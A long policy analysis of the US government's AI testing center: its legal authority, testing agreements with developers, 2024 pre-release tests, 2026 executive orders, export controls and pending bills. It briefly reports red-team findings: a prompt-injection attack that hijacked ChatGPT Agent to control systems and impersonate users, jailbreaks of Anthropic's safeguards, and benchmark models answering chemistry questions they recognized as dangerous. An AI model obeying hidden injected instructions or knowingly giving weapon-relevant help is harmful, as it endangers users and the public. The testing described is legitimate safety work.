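Congress authorized CRADAs in 1986 to help move federal research into commercial use. An agency may let the director of a laboratory it operates sign them on its behalf. The other party can be a company, a university, a nonprofit or a state or local government. Both parties can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner. The agreement must specify research or development that fits the laboratory's mission.

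Under a research agreement for model testing, a developer might supply a model with its safeguards removed and some of its engineers' time, while NIST supplied scientists, test questions and computing power. If a NIST scientist invented a better jailbreak detector during the work, the developer would have the option of an exclusive license in an agreed field, and the government would keep the right to use the invention. These terms suit a laboratory that wants a manufacturer to commercialize its discoveries, but they are awkward for a tester that deals with several competing developers, which may be one reason NIST chose memoranda.

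The institute did use cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for its consortium, a group of outside organizations that worked with it on guidelines and test methods. NIST invited organizations to join in November 2023 and announced more than 200 members the following February, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Members generally signed a CRADA and offered expertise or other resources. Anthropic and OpenAI both belonged, but membership did not require them to submit unreleased models, so the institute still needed separate agreements with them.

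### How the law protects company secrets

The Trade Secrets Act protects a developer whatever form its agreement takes. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authorization can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be fired. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a company cannot sue under the act itself, but the company can ask a court to block an agency from disclosing information in violation of it.

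The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in a memorandum would provide that assurance. Model weights and internal documents about safeguards should easily qualify for the exemption.

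Test results are harder to protect because the government creates them. If a NIST scientist finds a string of text that defeats a model's safeguards, NIST did not obtain that finding from the developer. Exemption 4 might still cover the parts of a report that would reveal the developer's own information. Under section 3710a, NIST may not disclose a partner's confidential information, and it may protect results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. If a memorandum does not qualify as a research agreement, NIST would need another ground for withholding the string, such as classifying it.

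These laws mainly limit disclosure outside the government, so keeping information from regulators is still a matter for the agreement itself.

### The joint tests of 2024

The US and UK institutes published a report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 in December. They had tested both models before release. The table shows each model's score beside the best comparison model's score on the same test.

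| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | October 22, 2024 | December 5, 2024 |
| Domains tested | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| US hacking test, 40 public challenges | 32.5 percent; best comparison 35 percent | 45 percent; best comparison 35 percent |
| UK hacking test, "apprentice" level | 36 percent; best comparison 29 percent | 46 percent; best comparison 46 percent |

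Neither model seemed to show a sudden leap in hacking ability. On the US test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges at least once in ten attempts, four more than the best comparison model. With so few challenges, the standard error of o1's score was about eight percentage points, so its lead was at most weak evidence that it was better. At an easier level of the UK test, o1 solved 79 percent of the tasks, while the best comparison model solved 90 percent.

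Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on AI development. The institute asked it to improve other machine-learning models and scored the results from 0 percent, for no improvement, to 100 percent, for the most improvement humans had achieved. NIST reported an average score of 57 percent, versus 48 percent for the best comparison model.

During their limited access to each model, staff had to run trial versions of the tests, find and fix faults that might hide its abilities, and then run the full set. This took more work with o1 because, according to the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, ran the tests, found more faults and ran the full set again. A better-optimized version might have scored higher. The version they tested also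 lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release.

Hacking experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of o1's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. Other agencies were therefore helping the institute within weeks of the memorandum, before any of its deadlines for classified testing.

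The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The testers had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, and expected real users to find techniques they had missed. Both models might therefore have been more capable than their scores suggested. The institutes wanted to run longer tests after release, as far as their agreements with companies allowed. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

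The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the Claude results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions" about the state of AI safety. The jailbreak results support some of that concern. The biology test is weaker evidence of danger because it measured general laboratory research skills, not the ability to make a weapon.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI, like Anthropic, received the institutes' initial findings before release. The 2024 reports cover what the models could do, and two accounts that the companies published on September 12, 2025 describe the fixes more clearly.

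OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The center had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent through hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

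Anthropic gave the US and UK testers models with no safeguards, prototypes of its jailbreak filters, internal documents on known weaknesses, and the scores its filters assigned to each attempt. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw, but does not identify which government's testers found the jailbreak.

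These accounts come from the companies, and both had an interest in presenting the partnerships as successful. But the fixes are specific, and the testers would have taken longer to find some of the flaws without information that outsiders lack.

### The renegotiated agreements of 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, these terms offered agencies such as the NSA a way to get access to companies' models.

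The center renegotiated its earlier partnerships, partly to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly left. NIST did not say which terms had changed, and it again described the agreements without publishing them.

Six days later, the Commerce Department's announcement was gone from its website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link first led to an error page and later to the center's home page. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* linked the removal to a fight over AI policy among the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and officials friendlier to industry. That link is plausible, but it does not show who ordered the removal. Deleting the announcement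 did not by itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported, citing two people familiar with the center, that it was still testing frontier models.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump published the accord, so outsiders can compare the companies' conduct with its text, which they cannot do with the testing memoranda. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

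### Whether consent is enough

A tester that depends on a developer's consent cannot insist on more time, fuller access or publication. The 2024 tests suggest that lack of time was a problem, since the institutes wrote that longer evaluations would allow firmer conclusions. A law could have set a minimum testing period, but under the memoranda the institute probably had to accept whatever time the developer's launch schedule allowed.

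Voluntary agreements have worked better for access. Anthropic gave testers its filter scores and a list of known weaknesses, which a regulator writing a rule in 2024 might not have known to request. A company legally required to provide "access to the model" might have offered only the public version and had its lawyers contest anything further. But the refusal in Britain shows that even a cooperative developer can turn down some requests.

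The government itself has lately been the obstacle to publishing test results. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated in tests whose results the institutes published at length in 2024. According to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments in June 2026. A statute that only required companies to submit models would not have prevented that.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) takes the criticism too far. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose, but the center also runs its own tests. The argument is stronger for the public, which can no longer read the center's findings and has to rely mostly on what companies disclose.

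Transformer also complained that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has to listen to the center. It noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models listed multiple flaws found by the UK institute and none found by the center. The center's reliance on companies' consent cannot alone explain that difference, because the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either. But the UK institute has more than three times the center's staff and, according to Transformer, more influence within its own government.

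The voluntary approach produced results sooner. The center completed dozens of evaluations, while the bureau's reporting rule never took effect. This is a good reason to have started with consent but a weaker reason to rely on it permanently, since the rule failed partly because a new president revoked the order behind it.

Developers may also have become less free to refuse testing. Under the 2026 order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of early access and disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates". The Commerce Department has since imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer reported that the center's evaluations seemed to have little influence on the outcome. A developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse a test by an office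 in the same department. That pressure could give the center more access, but Commerce's leaders and the White House control the pressure and can apply it for reasons unrelated to the test results.

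## What the role rested on after the memorandum was repealed

The center kept its title as industry's primary contact when Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum on June 5, 2026, because the Commerce Department had restated that role on its own authority a year earlier. The center lost the parts of the role that only a president could give it, mainly the duties the memorandum had placed on other agencies. Within weeks, the department was using one of its own compulsory powers against a company that had volunteered for testing, and the center had little say in it.

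### The renaming of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's new name on June 3, 2025, in a statement complaining that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". He did not need Congress's permission, because no statute named the institute and a secretary can generally rename and reorganize the department's own offices.

The 2024 memorandum was still in force, and a new name for the same office did not cancel the tasks it had assigned. For the next year the role therefore had two sources, which overlapped but did not match:

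| | 2024 memorandum | June 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The president | The secretary of commerce |
| Purpose of the contact role | Voluntary testing before and after release | Testing and collaborative research |
| What the work covers | "Safety, security, and trustworthiness" of frontier models | "Harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI systems |
| Risks to test for | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy and, where appropriate, civil rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons |
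| Foreign models | Not among the institute's testing tasks | The center leads assessments of them |
| Other agencies | Must share test results within 30 days | The center will coordinate with them |

Some of these changes had little legal effect. The announcement left the word "voluntary" out of its sentence on the contact role, but it later described the center's agreements with developers as voluntary, and Lutnick had no power to make them mandatory. The center could also keep testing whether models act autonomously, since the announcement listed risks only as examples. NIST's statutes still covered safety and trustworthiness, whether or not the secretary mentioned them.

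The new tasks changed the office more. The center was to look for hidden backdoors in rival countries' models, track international competition in AI, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last job is hard to reconcile with testing, because a foreign regulator deciding whether to trust the center's results would be dealing with an office also instructed to oppose some of that regulator's rules.

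The more important difference was that the memorandum carried a president's instruction, which other departments had to obey. Lutnick could direct the head of NIST and the department's other bureaus, but not the NSA or the Energy Department. Other departments could therefore ignore his description of the office as industry's primary contact "within the U.S. Government".

### What the AI Action Plan assigned

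The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In a later fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House said the plan called for removing "onerous regulations". The plan also gave the center many tasks.

The center's most important assignment was close to the memorandum's. It was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with help from agencies that have expertise in hacking and in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The center was also to examine whether foreign AI systems used in American infrastructure contained backdoors, and to study how far Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. The plan called for publishing the results of the study of Chinese models "as appropriate". The center's smaller tasks included hosting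 meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare evaluation methods, and helping developers guard their models against theft.

Trump had ordered officials to write the plan, but it only lists "recommended policy actions". The entries on the center set no deadlines for finishing tests, required no reports to the president, and did not require other agencies to share their test results. Still, officials who want to keep their jobs tend to treat a president's published priorities as instructions, and the center later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to reflect the plan. Trump did not withdraw the plan in June 2026, so it remains the closest thing the center has to a White House instruction to test American models.

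### The order of June 2, 2026

The White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave most of the decisions about frontier models to other departments and does not name the center. Section 3 puts three officials in charge of testing: the secretary of the treasury, the defense secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to act, in consultation with several others, including the secretary of commerce acting through NIST's director.

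They had two jobs. The first was to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, and the order does not include Commerce or NIST among the officials the director must consult. The second job was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access to the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of these partners.

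Suppose a developer in September 2026 had a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer could approach the government under the order, and the NSA would decide whether the model was covered. If it was, the developer could offer access for up to 30 days before the model went to trusted partners. The center might do some of the testing if NIST's director was asked for help, but the order would not direct the developer to the center first. Under the 2024 memorandum, the institute would have been the primary contact for arranging those tests.

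The executive order's wording on Commerce changed shortly before Trump signed it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a May draft that the White House had rejected. The draft had officials consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order had them go through Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The change matched the chain of command in NIST's main statute. It also gave Lutnick a formal place in discussions about testing that the draft had reserved for NIST's director.

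The draft would also have allowed up to 90 days of early access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR, and the signed order set the period at 30. The difference matters a great deal to testers. The American and British institutes found their time with models too short in 2024, even though their tests were far simpler than those a classified hacking evaluation is likely to require.

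The order is also narrower than the memorandum. A model becomes "covered" because of its hacking ability, so one that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. The center can still test such a model under its agreements, but after the memorandum's repeal, no presidential order directed it to do so.

Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had the same language. The clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, an omission that soon became important.

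### How the memorandum ended

Three days later Trump signed a new national security memorandum on the government's own use of AI. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

The White House's stated reasons for the repeal concerned how agencies buy and use AI and had little to do with testing companies' models. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the Biden memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum also criticizes the bureaucracy that slowed the military's use of AI, as well as dependence on single vendors. The testing role was part of the Biden memorandum and was repealed with the rest of it.

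NSPM-11 is addressed to 15 officials, including the secretaries of energy and homeland security and the director of the FBI, but not the secretary of commerce. It does not mention NIST or the center, though it gives other agencies work that overlaps with the center's. Within 120 days, or by October 3, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA were to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These could include joint red-team exercises, shared intelligence on threats and help with vetting staff. One aim was to stop "distillation", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

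The 2024 memorandum named one primary contact, but the new one tells agencies to "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners when practicable". An NSA official who calls OpenAI directly to propose a joint exercise is doing what the president asked. The official might be wise to tell the center, but the president no longer instructs agencies to treat it as the first contact for testing.

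The repeal affected each part of the role differently:

| Part of the role | Basis after June 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Industry's primary contact | Lutnick's June 2025 announcement |
| Unclassified testing of American models | NIST's statutes, company agreements and the Action Plan |
| Receiving other agencies' test results within 30 days | None; agencies may still share them |
| Being the primary channel for warnings to developers | None; the center can still warn a company about its own findings |
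| Annual report to the president on testing | None |
| Testing for hacking on the government's behalf | Mostly moved to the NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security under the 2026 order |

The first two rows show why the center could keep working. Congress had authorized NIST to study AI systems before any president gave the institute a special role, and the companies' consent did not depend on the memorandum. The agreement with Scale AI, for example, outlasted two changes of name and the repeal, and it produced its first benchmark in October 2026. FedScoop dates the agreement's announcement to February 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute.

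The real losses from the repeal are in the third and fourth rows. NIST's statutes contain little about speaking for other agencies, and a secretary of commerce cannot supply the missing authority. If the NSA found a serious flaw in a model in July 2026, it could tell the developer itself, ask the center to do so, or keep the finding secret. Under the memorandum, it would have had to share its results with the institute, as far as classification rules allowed.

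"Associated guidance" is vaguer, but it most naturally refers to the separate framework on national security agencies' use of AI, which the White House had issued with the 2024 memorandum. It probably does not cover the technical guidance that NIST wrote for developers, since NIST could issue that under its own statutes.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The center had never been able to stop a release, but its parent department took a similar step in the summer of 2026. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the affected model went offline.

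Anthropic launched Fable, the version meant for general use, on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order disclaiming mandatory licensing. The block on Fable must have come after that. Chris Fall, whose resignation became public on July 21, was still the center's director when Transformer described the pressure to lift the block. Most of the episode therefore took place within about six weeks.

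Transformer's account does not identify the regulation or letter that the department used. The authority probably came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the secretary of commerce, on the president's behalf, require a license before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also run Biden's survey of AI developers, administers the act. It can issue a general rule or write to a single company to say that a particular product now needs a license. A letter is faster than a rule and need not be public. In 2022 the bureau used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

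An export control does not by its terms stop Americans from using a model in the United States. But the regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and an online AI service has foreign customers both in the United States and abroad. It is doubtful that a customer who only types questions into a hosted model receives an export, since the bureau has generally not treated the use of software on someone else's servers as one. A company that received such an order might still shut the service down for everyone while it worked out whom it could lawfully serve. That would explain how an export restriction could take a model offline, though this is an inference.

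The act is far stronger than anything available to NIST. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted decisions under the act from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a company that sues has to argue that the government violated the Constitution or went clearly beyond the statute. Because the bureau can attach conditions to a license, it could in principle require a developer to have a model tested before selling it abroad. This authority, which belongs to a bureau other than NIST, is the closest the department has to a power to compel testing.

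Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president. They included David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser; White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have mattered less, even though he held the statutory power. When the White House first responded to Mythos, the officials weighing in also included Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Transformer's list, taken from Politico's reporting, included nobody from NIST.

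Fall became involved the following Monday, holding technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, and the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to check because the center's assessment is not public. Alarming test results may have prompted the block, or officials may have ignored reassuring ones. No law required anyone to wait for the results or explain a departure from them. In his 2025 announcement, Lutnick told the center to work with the department's other bureaus, including the export control bureau, but he did not give it a formal say in decisions.

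The block ended after Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Transformer does not give the terms or the date. A Fable model was generally available again by November 9, when Anthropic released version 5.2.

The episode also complicates the center's dealings with developers. In 2024 the department kept its testers separate from the bureau that could penalize companies, but a developer that wants to keep its test results from that bureau must rely mainly on its agreement with the center. Since the summer of 2026, developers have had more reason to read that agreement closely before handing over a model with its safeguards removed.

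### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had a similar experience without, so far as is known, a formal order. The administration delayed and then approved its model GPT-5.6, and Transformer reported that the center was only peripherally involved. No statute requires approval for an AI model, and the 2026 order's voluntary framework was not yet finished. OpenAI may have agreed to wait. If so, its agreement was legally voluntary, but it came shortly before or after the government took a competitor's model offline.

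The framework was due on August 1, and a White House official said two days later that the tests were final. In the fall, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework's text.

Part of the secrecy is easy to explain. The order classifies the process for measuring hacking ability, and developers can more easily train a model to pass a published test. The order also never required officials to publish the framework. But these reasons apply less well to the terms offered to companies, such as how a developer applies, what access the government expects and how long a review can last. The administration could publish those terms without revealing any test questions. In September it published the companies' voluntary accord, which covers some of the same ground.

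Adam Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article of October 13 (Conner, 2026). Conner asked, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost the chance to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. If the framework does restrict sharing, Anthropic's refusal to give the institute access may not have been entirely its own choice.

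The argument for calling this licensing is that a developer submits a model, the NSA decides whether it is covered, and the government examines it before others get access. A licensing system also needs some consequence for going ahead without permission. No such consequence in the framework has been made public, but the export controls showed that the government can impose one by other means. A developer deciding whether to skip a voluntary review therefore has to consider whether Commerce might respond with a letter.

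The administration says the whole arrangement depends on cooperation. The order rules out using section 3 to create a license, and the official who announced the August tests called them voluntary. Vice President JD Vance made the broader case at the White House on September 29, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

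The administration is right about the law. A developer that declined to take part would violate nothing in the order, and the government would need another statute to punish it. Conner's label describes the events of June and July better than the framework, which nobody can judge without reading it. The label also fits some developers better than others. A company that sells to foreign customers and federal agencies has a lot to lose by refusing a review, while one that has already published its model's weights has less to lose because the government cannot recall the copies.

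For the center, its place in the process matters more than the dispute over labels. Reuters reported in October that the center plays a role in the framework, and Transformer had earlier relayed reports that the role would be "crucial". Neither specified what the center would do. Its staff could be running many of the tests, which would make it more important than it appears from the order's text. But that importance would come from an unpublished document that the White House can revise without telling the public.

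### The center's leadership and its silence

The White House began taking a closer interest in the center before the memorandum was repealed. In April 2026 it stepped in to remove Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became head of the center, a small office inside NIST. The removal went ahead regardless of who had the legal authority to fire the center's head. Transformer attributed it partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

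Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the center in about the same month. Fall replaced Burns and served for three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. This simplified the chain of authority in one respect, because the AI section of NIST's statute gives several of its powers specifically to the agency's director. It also left the center without anyone whose only job was to run it.

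In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. It needed no new legal authority to do so, because NIST's statutes had always left publication optional and the Action Plan called for it only "as appropriate". In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, even though the center tests its models. OpenAI had just been through the delay of GPT-5.6, and dealing with a well-staffed technical office is probably easier than dealing with whichever officials have the most influence with the president at the time.

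The center's weakness did not come from a lack of skill. Transformer described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, citing Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and is now the center's head of AI safety.

### The position in December 2026

The center's third name, CAISSI, uses the vocabulary that Trump ordered agencies to adopt in September, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). As in 2025, the center was easy to rename because Congress had not written its name into law. If it had, the administration would have had to keep the old name for legal purposes.

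The center's work continues. Scale AI's new chemistry benchmark, DualChem, consists of questions whose answers could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon. FedScoop reported that models answered about half of them accurately, and the best model answered about 67 percent. Models often recognized that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, told FedScoop that the government would have to interpret the results and make any policy decisions itself.

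Those decisions may increasingly involve the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in a social media post on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Bessent. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, and its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult outside groups, including consumers and religious organizations.

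None of these accounts lists Lutnick or Raman as a member or gives the center a part in the task force's work. A task force created this way has no statutory powers, but its members do. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and the Pentagon can decide which models to buy. The center has no comparable power, although it may know more about the models than most of the task force's members.

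The force could still give the center the job of monitoring the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed in September. The accord sets out four layers of safety controls, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies were keeping their promises. The center has staff who know how to test safeguards and already has agreements with most of the signers, so it would be a natural choice, but no public document assigns it this job.

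The planned move of three senior center officials to the White House would further separate the center's work from its legal basis. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The officials might gain influence there, but NIST's testing functions and its power to sign research agreements would stay with the secretary and NIST's director. If Kratsios told the center to drop a test and Raman told it to go ahead, Raman would have the better claim under the statute, though Trump could settle the dispute informally.

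## Bills to put the institute into law

Members of Congress have been trying since 2024 to write the institute into law, but none of their bills has passed. The texts show what the drafters thought the existing arrangement lacked. The first bills would mainly have made the institute permanent. By the summer of 2026, some of the same sponsors wanted compulsory audits and a power to stop a dangerous model. The bill that goes furthest does not mention the center.

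### The 2024 attempts

In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with two colleagues. The bill would have established the institute within NIST and kept its work voluntary. The committee approved it in July. In September, the House Science Committee approved a counterpart bill from Jay Obernolte, which would have created a similar center at NIST under another name.

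Neither bill got a floor vote before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, so both lapsed. Time was short, and the November 2024 election probably hurt their chances too. Republicans had little reason to make permanent an office that many of them associated with an executive order Trump had promised to repeal.

Another Senate bill from the previous U.S. Congress addressed a possible gap in the government's legal powers. Its findings cited testimony from a September 2023 hearing that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to national security risks from frontier models. Writing a voluntary institute into law would not have given the government those powers.

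### Four texts from 2026

The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) revives the 2024 bill with the same four sponsors. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a much longer discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They reworked its provisions on frontier models into the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which they introduced in July.

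The House Science column below follows the text of June 16, shortly before the committee voted.

| | S. 3952 | House Science bill | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the center? | Yes | Yes, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation | Yes | No |
| Is testing voluntary? | Yes | Yes | Government tests are; outside audits are compulsory for large developers | No government tests; outside audits and assessments are compulsory for larger developers |
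| Makes the center industry's contact? | No | Not in those words, but it would run the process for testing agreements | No | No |
| Gives it power over companies? | No | No | Yes: it could order extra audits and refer violations to the attorney general | Not the center; the secretary of commerce could suspend a model |
| Moves it out of NIST? | No | No, but allows a study of a move within Commerce | Unclear; the secretary would establish it | No; creates a separate under secretary in Commerce |
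| Money authorized | No sum for the center | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum; fees cover registration costs |
| Expires after | No limit for the center; seven years for a joint testing program | Five years | Three years | No limit |

None of the four bills would make the center industry's primary contact in the government or restore other agencies' duty to send it their test results, a duty that ended with the 2024 memorandum.

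The two texts that come closest would include the center's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. A president might object that Congress cannot choose his advisers. Even if he complied, the director could speak in meetings but would have no right to the NSA's findings.

### The case for codifying the voluntary role

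The case for the two modest bills is that the voluntary system works and mainly needs protection from future officeholders. A statute would stop a secretary from closing the center, and companies could rely on it when making plans. This position also has the broadest support, and Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee approved its bill unanimously.

The House Science bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a developer gives the center to regulate the developer's related activities, a protection the present arrangement lacks. A company that handed over a model with its safeguards removed could cite the statute to argue that the Commerce Department's export control bureau may not use that material against it. The protection covers only information the developer provides. If the center's own scientists discovered that the model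 could break into a power grid, the government could argue that the discovery belonged to the center and was not protected.

S. 3952 protects companies more bluntly, which could make the center less useful. Only the company and the center could see material that the company considers confidential. Other agencies could get only aggregated information with identifying details removed. The NSA, for example, would have to get the confidential material from the company itself, even though the center's current agreements let evaluators from other agencies take part in its tests.

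The same drafting also causes a problem for the bill's testing program, which NIST and the Energy Department would run together, using classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. But the bill limits access to confidential material to the company and NIST so, read literally, it would prevent Energy Department staff from seeing some of what they were supposed to test.

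Neither bill would prevent what happened to the center in 2026. Under the House bill, the secretary of commerce would appoint the director through the head of NIST, with no fixed term and no protection from being fired. Publishing test results would be optional, so an administration could still keep them secret. S. 3952 would require the center to publish security tools and guidelines, but not its assessments of particular models.

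### The $20 million ceiling

Obernolte told the Science Committee that the $20 million a year in his bill was "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. According to Roll Call, he offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, the figure in the discussion draft. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially hired technical experts, whom the center could pay as much as the vice president earns.

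Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also favored more money but wanted to authorize the center in a way "that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Roll Call does not report what the obstacle was. House Republican leaders generally expect bills authorizing new spending to offset it with cuts elsewhere, which may explain the caution. The $20 million is better read as a placeholder than as an estimate of testing costs.

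The bill's authorized amount is also less than the $27 million that the Trump administration requested for the center in 2027. Appropriators can exceed an authorized amount, but House rules allow a member to object if they do, unless the House waives the rule. The figure was meant to help the bill pass, but it could later give opponents a reason to hold down the center's budget. With $100 million, the center would have more funding than its British counterpart.

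### The study of moving the center

The House Science bill would put the center in NIST and allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether it should stay there. The study could consider moving the center to another Commerce agency or making it a separate agency within the department. It would also recommend how much money and what further powers the center should have. Any study would go to two congressional committees within 30 days.

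The discussion draft had left the center's location more open. It required the secretary to establish the center but did not specify where, and it required the center's director to work with "laboratories and other organizations" of NIST, which fits a center inside NIST or beside it. The later bill settled the location for now, which would limit the secretary's present freedom to move the center.

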